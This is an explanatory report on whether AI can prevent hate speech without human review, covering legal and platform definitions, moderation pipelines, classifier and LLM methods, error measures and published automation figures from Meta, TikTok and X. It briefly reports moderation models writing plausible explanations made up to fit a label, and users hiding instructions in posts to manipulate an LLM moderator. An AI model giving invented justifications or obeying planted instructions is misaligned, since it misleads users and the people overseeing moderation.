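# Can AI prevent hate speech without human review?

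## What would it mean to prevent hate speech without human review?

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules or the law and deciding what to do about them. On large social media platforms, software scans posts and acts on some of them, while human reviewers read others and consider complaints from users who think a removal was wrong. Hate speech is, broadly, speech that attacks or dehumanises people, or calls for violence against them, because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. It is among the harder things to moderate, partly because the same words can attack a group in one post and condemn the attack in another.

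Platforms automated moderation in stages. They had long used spam filters, keyword lists and tools that recognise copies of known images, as the digital-rights group EFF recounted in July 2026. Yet in 2016 user reports still led to the vast majority of Facebook's removals. Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice-president for integrity at the time, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the company then built technology to look for violations nobody had reported. The 2020 pandemic shrank the moderation workforce and sped up automation. By 2024 machines made most moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews content decisions at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta has since begun to replace many of its remaining reviewers with AI, and some of its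 employees call the change a mess, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

The volume of content, the cost of reviewers and the harm to moderators are all reasons to do without human review. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a single quarter. A post keeps collecting views while it waits for a reviewer. Using large language models (general text models that can apply a written policy) for review could also save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to a Financial Times finding relayed by a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Review work can also do moderators serious psychological harm. EFF considers sparing them the main benefit of automation, though it adds that the people who train the models face a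 similar strain.

### What counts as hate speech

Laws and platforms define hate speech differently. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) sets the criminal-law minimum in the European Union. Every member state must punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group. A state may limit the offence to conduct that is likely to disturb public order, or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. The list does not include sexual orientation, sex or disability, but national law can go further.

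Platform rules go well beyond this. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers direct attacks on people because of their race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. The more severe of its two tiers includes slurs and comparisons of people to vermin or disease, and the other includes insults about intelligence and calls for exclusion. Meta's example of a call for exclusion is "No X allowed!", where X is a protected group. Meta forbids the phrase, but it is much less certain that a prosecutor could treat it as incitement to hatred.

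A lot of unpleasant speech falls under neither definition. "That referee is a clown" insults someone, but not over a protected characteristic. Meta would normally leave up "This religion's teachings are nonsense" because its policy protects people rather than concepts or institutions. "Followers of this religion are stupid" breaks the rule because it attacks the people. The Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), a recommendation to governments, similarly distinguishes hate speech that is a crime, hate speech that only civil or administrative law addresses, and offensive expression too mild for legal restriction. For the last category, it suggests education and counterspeech (speech that answers or condemns hate).

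The Council of Europe asks authorities to judge how severe an expression is by considering its content, the political and social context, the speaker's intent and status, how it spreads, how likely and imminent the harm is, the audience, and the group under attack. Most of these factors are not in the text of the post. Meta's exceptions raise the same difficulty. Meta lets users repeat a slur to condemn it, use one about themselves in an empowering way, or write satire, but it may remove the post if their intention is unclear. A system that works without human review has to make these judgments too, or it will get such posts wrong.

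### The path of a post

If someone on a Meta platform comments under a local news story that the town swimming pool should ban members of a certain religion, the software may react before the user posts the comment. When it detects a possible violation, it shows an alert that gives the user a chance to reword. According to the Oversight Board, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered such alerts over 12 weeks in 2023.

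Suppose the user publishes anyway. The post begins to collect views, and detection can happen at any time. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, may give the post a high score for hatefulness. If the post contains an image or a video, matching software may recognise it from a bank of items that reviewers have already judged. Another user may also report it. Meta now relies more on user reports. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that the company would aim its filters at illegal and high-severity violations and wait for user reports on the rest. Under that policy, a post about a swimming pool might well stay up until someone reports it.

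The platform then uses the score to decide what to do with the post. Kayyali describes a common arrangement for hate speech in which a post with a moderately high score goes to a human reviewer and only one with a very high score is removed automatically. Rosen described another option in 2021, which was that Facebook could show a post to fewer people if the system was not confident enough to remove it. The company chooses the cut-off scores and sometimes changes them. During the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered them for content from the region, and the Oversight Board found that this caught more violations but also removed a great deal of content that broke no rule.

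When a platform removes a post, it can also penalize the account. A user with enough violations can lose the ability to post, or lose the account itself. The Oversight Board warned that because automated systems work so quickly, violations can pile up and lead to an account being disabled.

The user can then appeal. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals over removals under its hate speech rules. But an appeal might not reach a person. One case involved footage of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, which was removed as graphic content rather than hate speech. Meta removed the post and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, and no one looked at the post until the case went further.

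### Where people act, and which roles could go

People can take part in this process at five points: they write the rules, including the thresholds for action; label the examples a classifier learns from; review individual posts; hear appeals; and audit the system by checking samples of what it did and what it missed.

A mistake at one of these places can affect many posts. In a case the Oversight Board examined, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of Meta's matching banks, and software then removed the image wherever it appeared. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but nobody responsible for auditing the bank acted on those appeals, and the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

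Meta's current plans keep people in most of these roles, but they will review fewer individual posts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) assigns human experts to write policy, train and test models, and monitor the models' performance. People will also continue to make some individual decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta (2026) does not promise that people will decide appeals over a single removed post, although according to the account that 凤凰网科技 relayed in June, human reviewers usually handle appeals.

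"Without human review" can therefore describe quite different arrangements, and it helps to fix three of them:

- No review before action. The system flags a post and removes it, and a person sees the case only if the author appeals.
- No review even on appeal. The system decides the appeal too. People still write the rules, label examples and audit the results, but nobody checks any individual decision.
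- No human control of any kind. Models also draft the rules, produce the labels and grade their own performance.

Strictly, preventing hate speech without human review means having no human review even on appeal, since a person who hears an appeal is reviewing a post. Evidence about one of the three arrangements does not necessarily apply to the others. For instance, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested what they call a fully automated setting, in which a platform would act on every tweet that a model flagged. Their results are evidence of how good a machine's first decisions are, but not of whether appeals to people would correct enough of the errors or whether a machine could hear those appeals.

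Having no human control is the most remote of the three, and Meta disclaims it, though the company has moved slightly in that direction. Meta's *Prevalence* describes estimating how much violating content users see by having people label a sample of views, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to help with this measurement too, which means that part of the auditing will rely on the same kind of technology as the enforcement.

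### Three meanings of "proactive"

Companies often describe their moderation as proactive, a word that is easy to misread. In Meta's statistics, it means that the company found a post before any user reported it. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the measure as the number of items Meta found and acted on before a report, divided by all the items it acted on. According to Rosen, the rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% when Facebook first published it to over 97% in 2021.

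The formula for the proactive rate excludes posts that nobody caught. If a platform carries 1,000 hateful posts and removes 100, 97 of which it found itself, its proactive rate is 97% even though 900 posts remain online. Facebook's situation may have been similar. Leaked documents that Tonneau and colleagues cite indicate that it removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021, the year of the 97% figure. Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The rate also doesn't measure how many people saw a post before Meta found it.

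In a more demanding sense, preventing hate speech means removing a post before many people see it. The useful measure is then the share of all views that are of hateful posts, which Rosen put at about 0.05%, or five in every 10,000. Facebook (2019) listed four reasons why users see harmful posts: detection comes too late, the post is waiting for review, the company looks at it and makes the wrong decision, or nobody detects it. Removing human review directly fixes only the wait. It could make wrong decisions more or less common, depending on how accurate the machine is, and it doesn't by itself help with posts the machine fails to detect.

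In the strictest sense, prevention means that a filter blocks the post before publication, so that nobody sees it. Meta's alerts also appear before publication but leave the choice to the user. Of the three meanings, only blocking is full prevention. Early removal limits how many people see a post, and many people can still see hate speech even when the proactive rate is high.

### The basic measures

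The same few measures come up in arguments about whether AI can do this job. Suppose a system scans 100 posts, ten of them hateful, and flags 12.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose 10 of 100 posts are hateful, and a system flags 12 posts, 8 of them hateful. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, 4 of 90, or about 4%. Prevalence is the share of all posts that are hateful, here 10%. Meta calculates prevalence from views, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one.

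The threshold is the score above which the system acts, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases another. If ten posts are hateful, a threshold high enough that the system flags only five posts, all of them hateful, gives 100% precision but only 50% recall. Lowering the threshold until the system flags 30 posts, including all ten hateful ones, raises recall to 100%, but two of every three flags are then wrong. Without human review, each wrong flag becomes a wrongful removal that a reviewer could have caught.

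Kayyali warns that a company can call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several things. In the technical sense, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, which is 94% in the table. A system that never flagged anything would score 90%. Meta's 2026 figure for wrongful removals, less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, needs similar care because it is a share of everything users posted. By the same calculation, the system in the table would have a mistake rate of 4% if it removed everything it flagged, although a third of its removals would be wrong. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

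The table also makes hate unrealistically common. Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages. At that level, a false-positive rate of 1% produces more wrong flags than right ones.

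## How does an automated system decide that a post is hateful?

An automated system can look for forbidden words, compare a post with material that people have already judged, score the post using a model trained on labelled examples, or give a language model the written policy and ask whether the post breaks it. Large platforms usually combine several of these methods. Each method makes different kinds of mistakes, so which one triggered a removal matters a good deal when nobody checks the result.

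### Word lists and matching

Software that uses a word list checks whether a post contains any of the words and phrases that people have compiled. A moderator can always explain a match by pointing to the entry that caused it. But *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) points out that lists flag harmless posts and miss hateful ones. One slur for transgender people is also mechanics' slang for a car's transmission, so a list that contains it flags posts about gearboxes. Users get past the list by changing a letter or two, or by writing about "global bankers" to attack Jews.

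Matching software reduces a whole image, video or text to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and looks for it in the platform's matching bank. Exact matching fails if somebody alters the item even slightly, so platforms also accept near matches. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of three images of a misleading headline about public health. The original breaks the rules, and so does a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top. The third image looks almost identical, but two changed words make the headline true. A platform that accepts loose matches deletes the true headline along with the screenshot, while one that requires close matches misses the screenshot. Hateful images pose the same problem when people repost them to condemn them. Matching also can't find anything new, so some other method has to catch the first copy.

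### Classifiers trained on labelled posts

A classifier can flag wording that isn't on any list or in any bank. Policy staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label thousands of posts, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then gives each new post a score between 0 and 1. With suitable examples, a classifier might learn that "global bankers" next to certain stereotypes is usually antisemitic.

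The classifier has to infer the policy from labelled posts, without seeing the policy itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it does this by learning what the posts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest. The model therefore learns any misunderstandings the annotators had, as well as accidental patterns in the posts. If most of the training posts that mention gay people are abusive, the word "gay" can raise the score by itself. Changing the policy requires new labels and new training, which is slow. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, reports that expert reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, and that getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months.

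Perspective API, the best-known tool of this kind, is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that has scored comments for "toxicity" since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

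*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, Jigsaw's service for scoring the toxicity of text, and its criticisms apply to many classifiers. Jigsaw counted a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation, and that covers a lot of speech that isn't hateful. The model scored each text without the conversation around it and ignored everything after the first 501 characters, a limit missing from the published documentation. An early version gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a change log, so the same text could get a different score later.

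The score was easy to misread because Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, or odds of nine to one. On a platform where three posts in 1,000 are toxic, the starting odds are 3 to 997 rather than even. Multiplying those odds by nine gives a chance of about 2.6% that a post with that score is toxic. A platform that removed everything above 0.9, expecting to be right nine times out of ten, would be wrong most of the time.

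### Language models with a written policy

An LLM can apply the policy directly. The prompt in Liu and colleagues' study contains an instruction, the policy and the content, and their example adds the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. The model outputs a chain of reasoning, a verdict and a probability for that verdict. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, gave this approach its name.

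Several moderation models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. They differ in how much control they give the operator. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accepts any policy the operator writes and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Google's ShieldGemma also takes a policy in the prompt, but it returns only a probability, computed from the relative likelihood the model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No". Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses 14 hazard categories, one of them hate, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe with a category. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, is mainly for screening conversations with chatbots, and its output doesn't name the kind of harm. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard alongside other systems and found that operators could steer only those whose policy is in the prompt.

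LLMs also have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard model, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run easily on all of a platform's content. An LLM can also give different verdicts on the same post when the same prompt is run again, particularly in borderline cases. And if the prompt forbids "hate speech" without defining it, the model relies on whatever definition it learned in training. Keydar and colleagues discuss a tutorial example that has this problem.

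### Images, video and speech

Automated systems can handle other media by turning as much as possible into text. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how software at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu extracts the writing in images, transcribes speech and samples frames from videos. Another model then condenses the results into a short statement of the post's main claim, plus about six to eight suspicious passages in their original wording. The original wording matters because a summary may drop the words that made the post hateful.

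Some moderation models can't process images. gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), so an operator has to convert images to text first. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), Mazzoni and Failla had another model write a neutral description of each image in posts from the social network Bluesky.

Converting a post's pictures, sound or video for analysis can lose its meaning. For example, someone might post a photograph of rats with the caption "Our new neighbours have moved in" in the week a refugee family arrives. The caption is friendly and a description of the photograph would be harmless, so a system that scores them separately would flag neither. A transcript leaves out a mocking tone of voice, and sampling frames from a video can miss a gesture. Multimodal models, which process pictures and words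 together, avoid some of these losses but cost more to run.

### Chaining cheap and costly models

Platforms limit the computation this takes by running a model that needs little compute before one that needs more. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TikTok's version, in which a "router" compares each new video with a bank of typical violations and drops those that aren't similar enough, removing 97.5% of the traffic. A multimodal LLM examines the rest and answers yes or no, and the system turns the relative probabilities of the two answers into a score.

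In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the chain cost 1.5% as much as running the large model on every video. The number of automatic actions rose by 41% and precision improved by 19%. Wang and colleagues don't give separate results for hate speech, but the design isn't specific to any kind of violation. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement in areas such as self-harm, where small classifiers select what its reasoning model examines. The first model can need very little computing power. The classifier in *LionGuard 2* (2025), built to catch unsafe text in Singapore's local slang, runs on a single ordinary processor.

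The drawback is that the large model can't flag a hateful post that the router doesn't forward. If the router forwards 90% of hateful videos and the large model flags 80% of those, the system catches 72%, and improving the large model could raise that to at most 90%. Operators therefore set the router's threshold low and accept that it will forward many harmless posts.

At Meta, the model that scores a post is separate from the system that deletes it, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer, so the company can change its thresholds without retraining the model.

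Thresholds only work if the scores are spread out, and Liu and colleagues found that those of reasoning models often aren't. The model's written reasoning usually determines its verdict, so the probability it then gives for a violation is close to 0 or 1 even in doubtful cases. Averaging several runs helped slightly. Having the model answer, go through specific sub-questions and then answer again helped more. On one of Meta's tasks, with the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct, the second method raised the share of violations caught from 5% to 59%.

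### One post through the chain

Suppose a woman finds a leaflet in her letterbox that calls a local religious minority vermin and demands that they leave town. She posts a photo of it with the caption "Charming neighbours we have." The scores below are invented, but the steps follow the designs above.

Software extracts the text of the leaflet. The text contains no slur, so it doesn't match the word list, and nobody has added the leaflet to the matching bank. If reviewers had added it after its author posted it, the system could delete the woman's post without processing her caption. A classifier then gives the post a score of 0.86, because comparisons of people to vermin were nearly always hateful in its training data. This platform automatically removes posts that score at least 0.95 and sends any others above 0.40 to an LLM, so this post goes to the LLM.

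The LLM receives the photograph, the caption and the policy, which allows users to repeat hateful speech in order to condemn it. The caption is probably sarcastic, but a supporter of the leaflet could also have written it, and the LLM gives the post a score of 0.45. The platform removes posts that score 0.90 or more, reduces the visibility of those from 0.70 to 0.90, leaves those below 0.30 alone and sends the rest, including this one, to a reviewer.

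If the prompt also includes the woman's recent posts, several of which defend the minority, the score might fall to 0.10 and the post would stay up. The same picture and caption posted by the leaflet's author, whose other posts repeat its message, might score 0.95. A platform without human review can't send a post that scores 0.45 to a moderator, so the company has to remove all posts in that middle range, make them all less visible or leave them all alone.

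### What changed with LLMs

LLMs improve on classifiers because they can use more context, they can give a reason for a decision, and operators can change the rules by editing text.

Context helps, as the example suggests. Meta says its newer systems handle regional code words, emoji and slang. It says they also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its previous systems covered about 80 languages. But the early results it has published concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, so they are weak evidence of how well the systems detect hate speech.

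Keydar and colleagues argue that the reasons an automated system gives for a decision only appear to explain it, and training experiments by Liu and colleagues support this. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model mainly for reaching the right label, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models that had first learned from worked examples kept writing full explanations, but some of these were plausible stories made up to fit the label, with no basis in the policy. A user who receives such an explanation learns a possible justification for the removal, which may not be the reason the system removed the post.

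### Does a new policy produce new decisions?

Being able to rewrite the rules matters most for a system without reviewers, because the prompt may be the main way for people to control it. OpenAI says it can update the policies of its internal moderation tool faster than it could retrain a classifier, but a quick update is useful only if the model's decisions follow the new policy.

*Alignment Inertia*, a September 2026 study from eBay by Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, tested how two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, moderate posts with and without a policy. The researchers used 500 tweets that earlier annotators had labelled as hate speech (150), offensive but not hateful (200) or neither (150). They first asked each model to answer REMOVE or ALLOW with no policy, which showed its default behaviour. They then supplied one of two policies. The permissive one removes only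 explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics and allows crude or offensive posts. The restrictive one removes anything that could offend, whatever the intent, and tells the model to remove when in doubt.

The researchers counted how often a policy reversed the model's default decision. For the permissive policy, they looked only at tweets the model had at first removed, and for the restrictive policy, only at those it had allowed. They call the share of decisions that changed the "override success rate" and the share that stayed the same "alignment inertia".

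| Tweets labelled as | Permissive, Llama | Permissive, Mistral | Restrictive, Llama | Restrictive, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23.3% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 0% (one tweet) |
| Offensive | 67.0% | 81.8% | 87.5% | 100% (13 tweets) |
| Neither | 74.5% | 88.5% | 37.4% | 51.4% |
| All | 50.9% | 73.4% | 48.0% | 58.1% |

The bottom row shows that between a quarter and half of the models' decisions stayed the same when the policy changed, but not all of these were failures to follow instructions, because many of the decisions should not have changed. According to the study's answer key, hate speech should still be removed under the permissive policy, and harmless tweets should still be allowed under the restrictive one. Of the 36 tweets that Mistral continued to allow under the restrictive policy, 35 were harmless.

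The offensive tweets are a fairer test because the permissive policy clearly allows them. Under that policy, Llama still removed 33% of those it had removed by default, and Mistral 18%, contrary to the operator's rules. Under the restrictive policy, both models removed most of the offensive tweets they had previously allowed, but there were few of these to test.

Inertia does not explain every error in the table, because the models also changed decisions that should have stayed the same. The permissive policy led Mistral to allow more than half of the hate speech it had previously removed, although some of those tweets may have fallen short of explicit dehumanisation. The restrictive policy led Llama to remove 37% of the harmless tweets it had previously allowed.

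Barreto and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or further training, on 1,500 examples labelled according to the new policy. Llama's override rate under the restrictive policy fell from 48.0% to 21.3%. The fall came from the harmless tweets, where the model now reversed only 5.1% of its earlier decisions to allow. That is a clear improvement by the study's own answer key, although Barreto and colleagues count the lower rate as a worsening. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the study can't show how far the strongest current models fail to apply a new policy, but it does show that an operator needs to test a rewritten policy on labelled posts before relying on it.

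Rewording a moderation policy can change a model's decisions, even when the rewording isn't meant to change the policy. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, 2,115 requests for music playlists and several versions of the same moderation rules. A version with different punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate overall, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but they produced different decisions on some of the same requests. An operator who switched between them and tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed that some requests accepted under one version were refused under the other. Chance and Chang added explicit definitions to help models recognise reclaimed slurs, but the definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

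A system can use past decisions for some of the judgments that written rules handle badly. Xiaohongshu's system keeps a library of 40,000 judged cases and finds the 16 most similar to a new post. Each of these that is similar enough counts as one vote for its own label. When the policy changes, staff relabel the stored cases without changing the models or the prompt. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person, so this design still depends on human review for unfamiliar posts. Mazzoni and Failla tested adding past cases to written rules, with mixed results. One model, Jev, became better at choosing the rule that a post had broken. For another, Laya, the added cases often changed how many posts it flagged without making it any better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

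In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (July 2026) argue that a rule in a prompt influences a model's output but doesn't guarantee it, and that better models won't change this. Instructions from the model's developer normally take priority over a platform's prompt, and users can hide instructions in their posts to manipulate the model. The researchers also expect the rules themselves to suffer, because policy writers will start to prefer wording that a machine applies consistently over wording that suits the community.

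The point about layers applies less to a platform that runs an open-weight model itself, since no outside company can insert instructions above the platform's own. Barreto and colleagues chose open models for this reason, and some resistance remained, which suggests that training can also conflict with the operator's rules. Neumann and colleagues present no experiment of their own. How often such conflicts lead to a wrong decision depends on the model.

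Their main objection, which doesn't depend on error rates, is that people should be able to contest a moderation decision and an LLM can't take responsibility for one. They argue that an LLM should therefore only assist or supplement human judgment. A company could reply that it is responsible for its software's decisions, as it already is when a word list deletes a post. But that is convincing only if a user who complains can reach someone with the power to reverse the decision, and a system with no human review even on appeal has no such person.

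## How much hate speech moderation already happens without people?

On April 10, 2018, Senator John Thune asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook distinguished hate speech from legitimate political argument. Zuckerberg replied that hate speech was one of the hardest problems for AI because it requires understanding slurs and nuance in many languages. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, he was "optimistic that over a 5- to 10-year period" Facebook would have AI able to handle some of those nuances and flag posts more accurately. Until then, he said, much of the work would depend on users reporting posts and employees reviewing them, and the error rate was higher than he liked.

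The ten years in Zuckerberg's forecast end in April 2028. The forecast was fairly modest, since he was describing tools that flag posts and leave the final decision to people. Facebook had about 15,000 people working on security and content review and was still hiring, and he promised more than 20,000 by the end of that year. His example of a success was terrorist propaganda. Of the ISIS and al-Qaida content that Facebook took down, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it.

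Platforms have since let machines make many of the final decisions too. TikTok makes more than 90% of its EU removals without human review, and LLMs now handle about half of the review requests that Meta used to send to people. Both figures cover every kind of violation. The share for hate speech alone is much harder to establish, and the best-known figure, from X, is only 0.25%.

### Meta

In January 2025, Meta narrowed its hate speech rules and began relying on user reports to find less severe violations. It dropped restrictions on what users could say about subjects such as immigration and gender, and allowed, for example, claims that gay or transgender people are mentally ill. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the January changes as steps "to allow more speech" and links a continuing fall in mistakes to more targeted use of automated systems.

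These changes reduced the amount of hate speech moderation that software does without a user report. A post that Meta's software would have removed in 2024 may now stay up because the rules allow it, or because the software acts on that kind of post only after someone reports it. Neither case appears in removal statistics.

The changes in 2026 concern who decides once a post is under review. In March, Meta said it would rely less on outside companies such as Accenture, which employ many of its moderators, and more on tools built on LLMs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta calls the goal "AI-first enforcement." It compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and will switch over only when the model has consistently done better than the existing systems in all its tests. People will still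 handle appeals against disabled accounts, reports to the police, and what Meta calls the most complex, high-impact decisions. It is unclear how many decisions that last group includes. For example, a borderline comment about a religious minority is complex, but a company that handles billions of posts may not regard it as high-impact.

By June, LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, the Financial Times found, and the company expected them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports these figures, along with Meta's claim that the models make fewer errors than people and complaints from some staff that the rollout is too fast. The models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. Meta had been using Google's Gemini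 for some of the work and told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the same Financial Times report differently, applying the 90% to content review in general, including ads. Its headline presents the figure as a share of staff. The narrower version, which limits the target to some types of content, is safer because it matches the account from 凤凰网科技 discussed earlier. Automating 90% of review tasks would also not necessarily replace 90% of staff, since the tasks left to people may be the slow ones. In both versions, 90% was a target for the end of 2026, and Meta had reached 50% by June.

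The automatic share of Meta's moderation is also higher than 50%, because that figure covers only cases that would otherwise have gone to a person. Classifiers and matching software had already settled many others. Suppose they settle 80 of every 100 cases and the other 20 used to go to reviewers. People would then decide ten cases in 100 if LLMs took half of those 20, and two if LLMs took 90% of them.

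None of this gives a figure for hate speech, and Meta's recent publications add little. In March 2026, Meta reported that the prevalence of violating content had stayed about the same in most areas during the last quarter of 2025. The exceptions it named were violent content on Facebook and nudity on Instagram, so hate speech probably changed little, but the summary doesn't give its prevalence or its proactive rate. Rosen's figures, 0.05% of views and a proactive rate of over 97%, date from 2021, when Meta had broader rules and searched for more kinds of violation, so they shouldn't be treated as current.

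### TikTok

TikTok publishes the clearest figures on automation, though they mostly combine all types of violation. It removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, which summarises the company's report under the EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review. TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions as accurate, its figure for precision. The remaining 2.4% of about 105 million automated removals amounts to roughly 2.5 million mistakes in six months.

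The share has since risen slightly. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million pieces of content in the EU, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). Its moderation staff for the region fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the latest report, although it had added 64 moderators since the previous report.

TikTok also reports separately on hate speech, under a code of conduct that commits platforms to respond quickly to notices of illegal hate speech in the EU. In the second half of 2025, it received 56,549 user reports of such content, covering 30,128 different items. Social Media Today reports that TikTok took a median of 3.05 hours to act, and that it reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. Its tools include image models that recognise hate group emblems, software that matches audio to earlier violations,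 and text review. TikTok also said that, of the content it removed for breaking its rules, it took down 96.3% before any user reported it. That figure appears in the hate speech report, but the wording doesn't limit it to hate speech.

The hate speech figures don't include the share of removals that were automated, and we can't work it out from the overall 93.8%. If machines alone made 93.8% of 112 million removals, people took part in about seven million. TikTok could have had a person check every hate speech removal and still have reported 93.8%, as long as there were fewer than seven million of them. It could also have automated nearly all of them. Regulated goods were among the largest categories of removals, and a machine can often judge a video that offers such goods for sale more easily than a sarcastic remark about immigrants.

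### X and YouTube

X, by contrast, seems to moderate very little hate speech without people. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of ways to protect moderators from distress, cites X's 2024 transparency report for the claim that automated systems alone handled only 0.25% of hate speech posts. In one passage, the figure is a share of the more than two million hate speech posts that X removed, which would mean about 5,000 automatic removals. In another, it is a share of the posts flagged for hate speech, which would normally include posts X decided to leave up.

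On either reading, the figure shows who made the decision. Software may still have found many of the posts and sent them to a moderator. Park and colleagues take the 99.75% that went to people as evidence that hate speech needs human judgment. It may be, but a company that chose not to automate this category would report the same number, however good its software was. The figure is also from 2024, before the strongest current models existed.

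X's reporting in the EU gives another reason for caution. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the records that platforms submit to an EU database of moderation decisions. X marked almost all of its records from the second half of 2025 as involving no automation, yet according to the same records it nearly always acted on the day the content appeared, which the researchers call implausible. Nearly all of those records concern synthetic media, so they don't refute the 0.25%, but they suggest that X may label some automated decisions as manual.

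YouTube offers no directly comparable figure. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that trained teams review videos flagged by members of its Priority Flagger program, whose reports are more often correct than those of ordinary users. It gives examples of videos flagged as hateful, but not the share of hate speech removals that machines made alone. The data YouTube files under the DSA cover all violations, not just hate speech, and have other problems.

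### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The main published figures look like a league table, but they are shares of different things.

| Platform | Figure | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | LLMs had replaced 50% of human review requests | By June 2026 | All violations | heise online |
| TikTok | 93.8% of violating content actioned automatically | EU, July to December 2025 | All violations, including comments | Mobile Marketing Reads |
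| TikTok | 94.1% of removals automated | EU, January to June 2026 | All violations | Social Media Today |
| X | 0.25% handled by automated systems alone | 2024 | Hate speech posts, either removed or flagged | Park and colleagues |

TikTok calculates its share from everything it removed, while Meta calculates its share only from the cases that software had not already settled, which are likely to be harder. Meta's share would be higher if it used TikTok's method, and TikTok's would probably be lower if it counted only the cases that used to go to reviewers.

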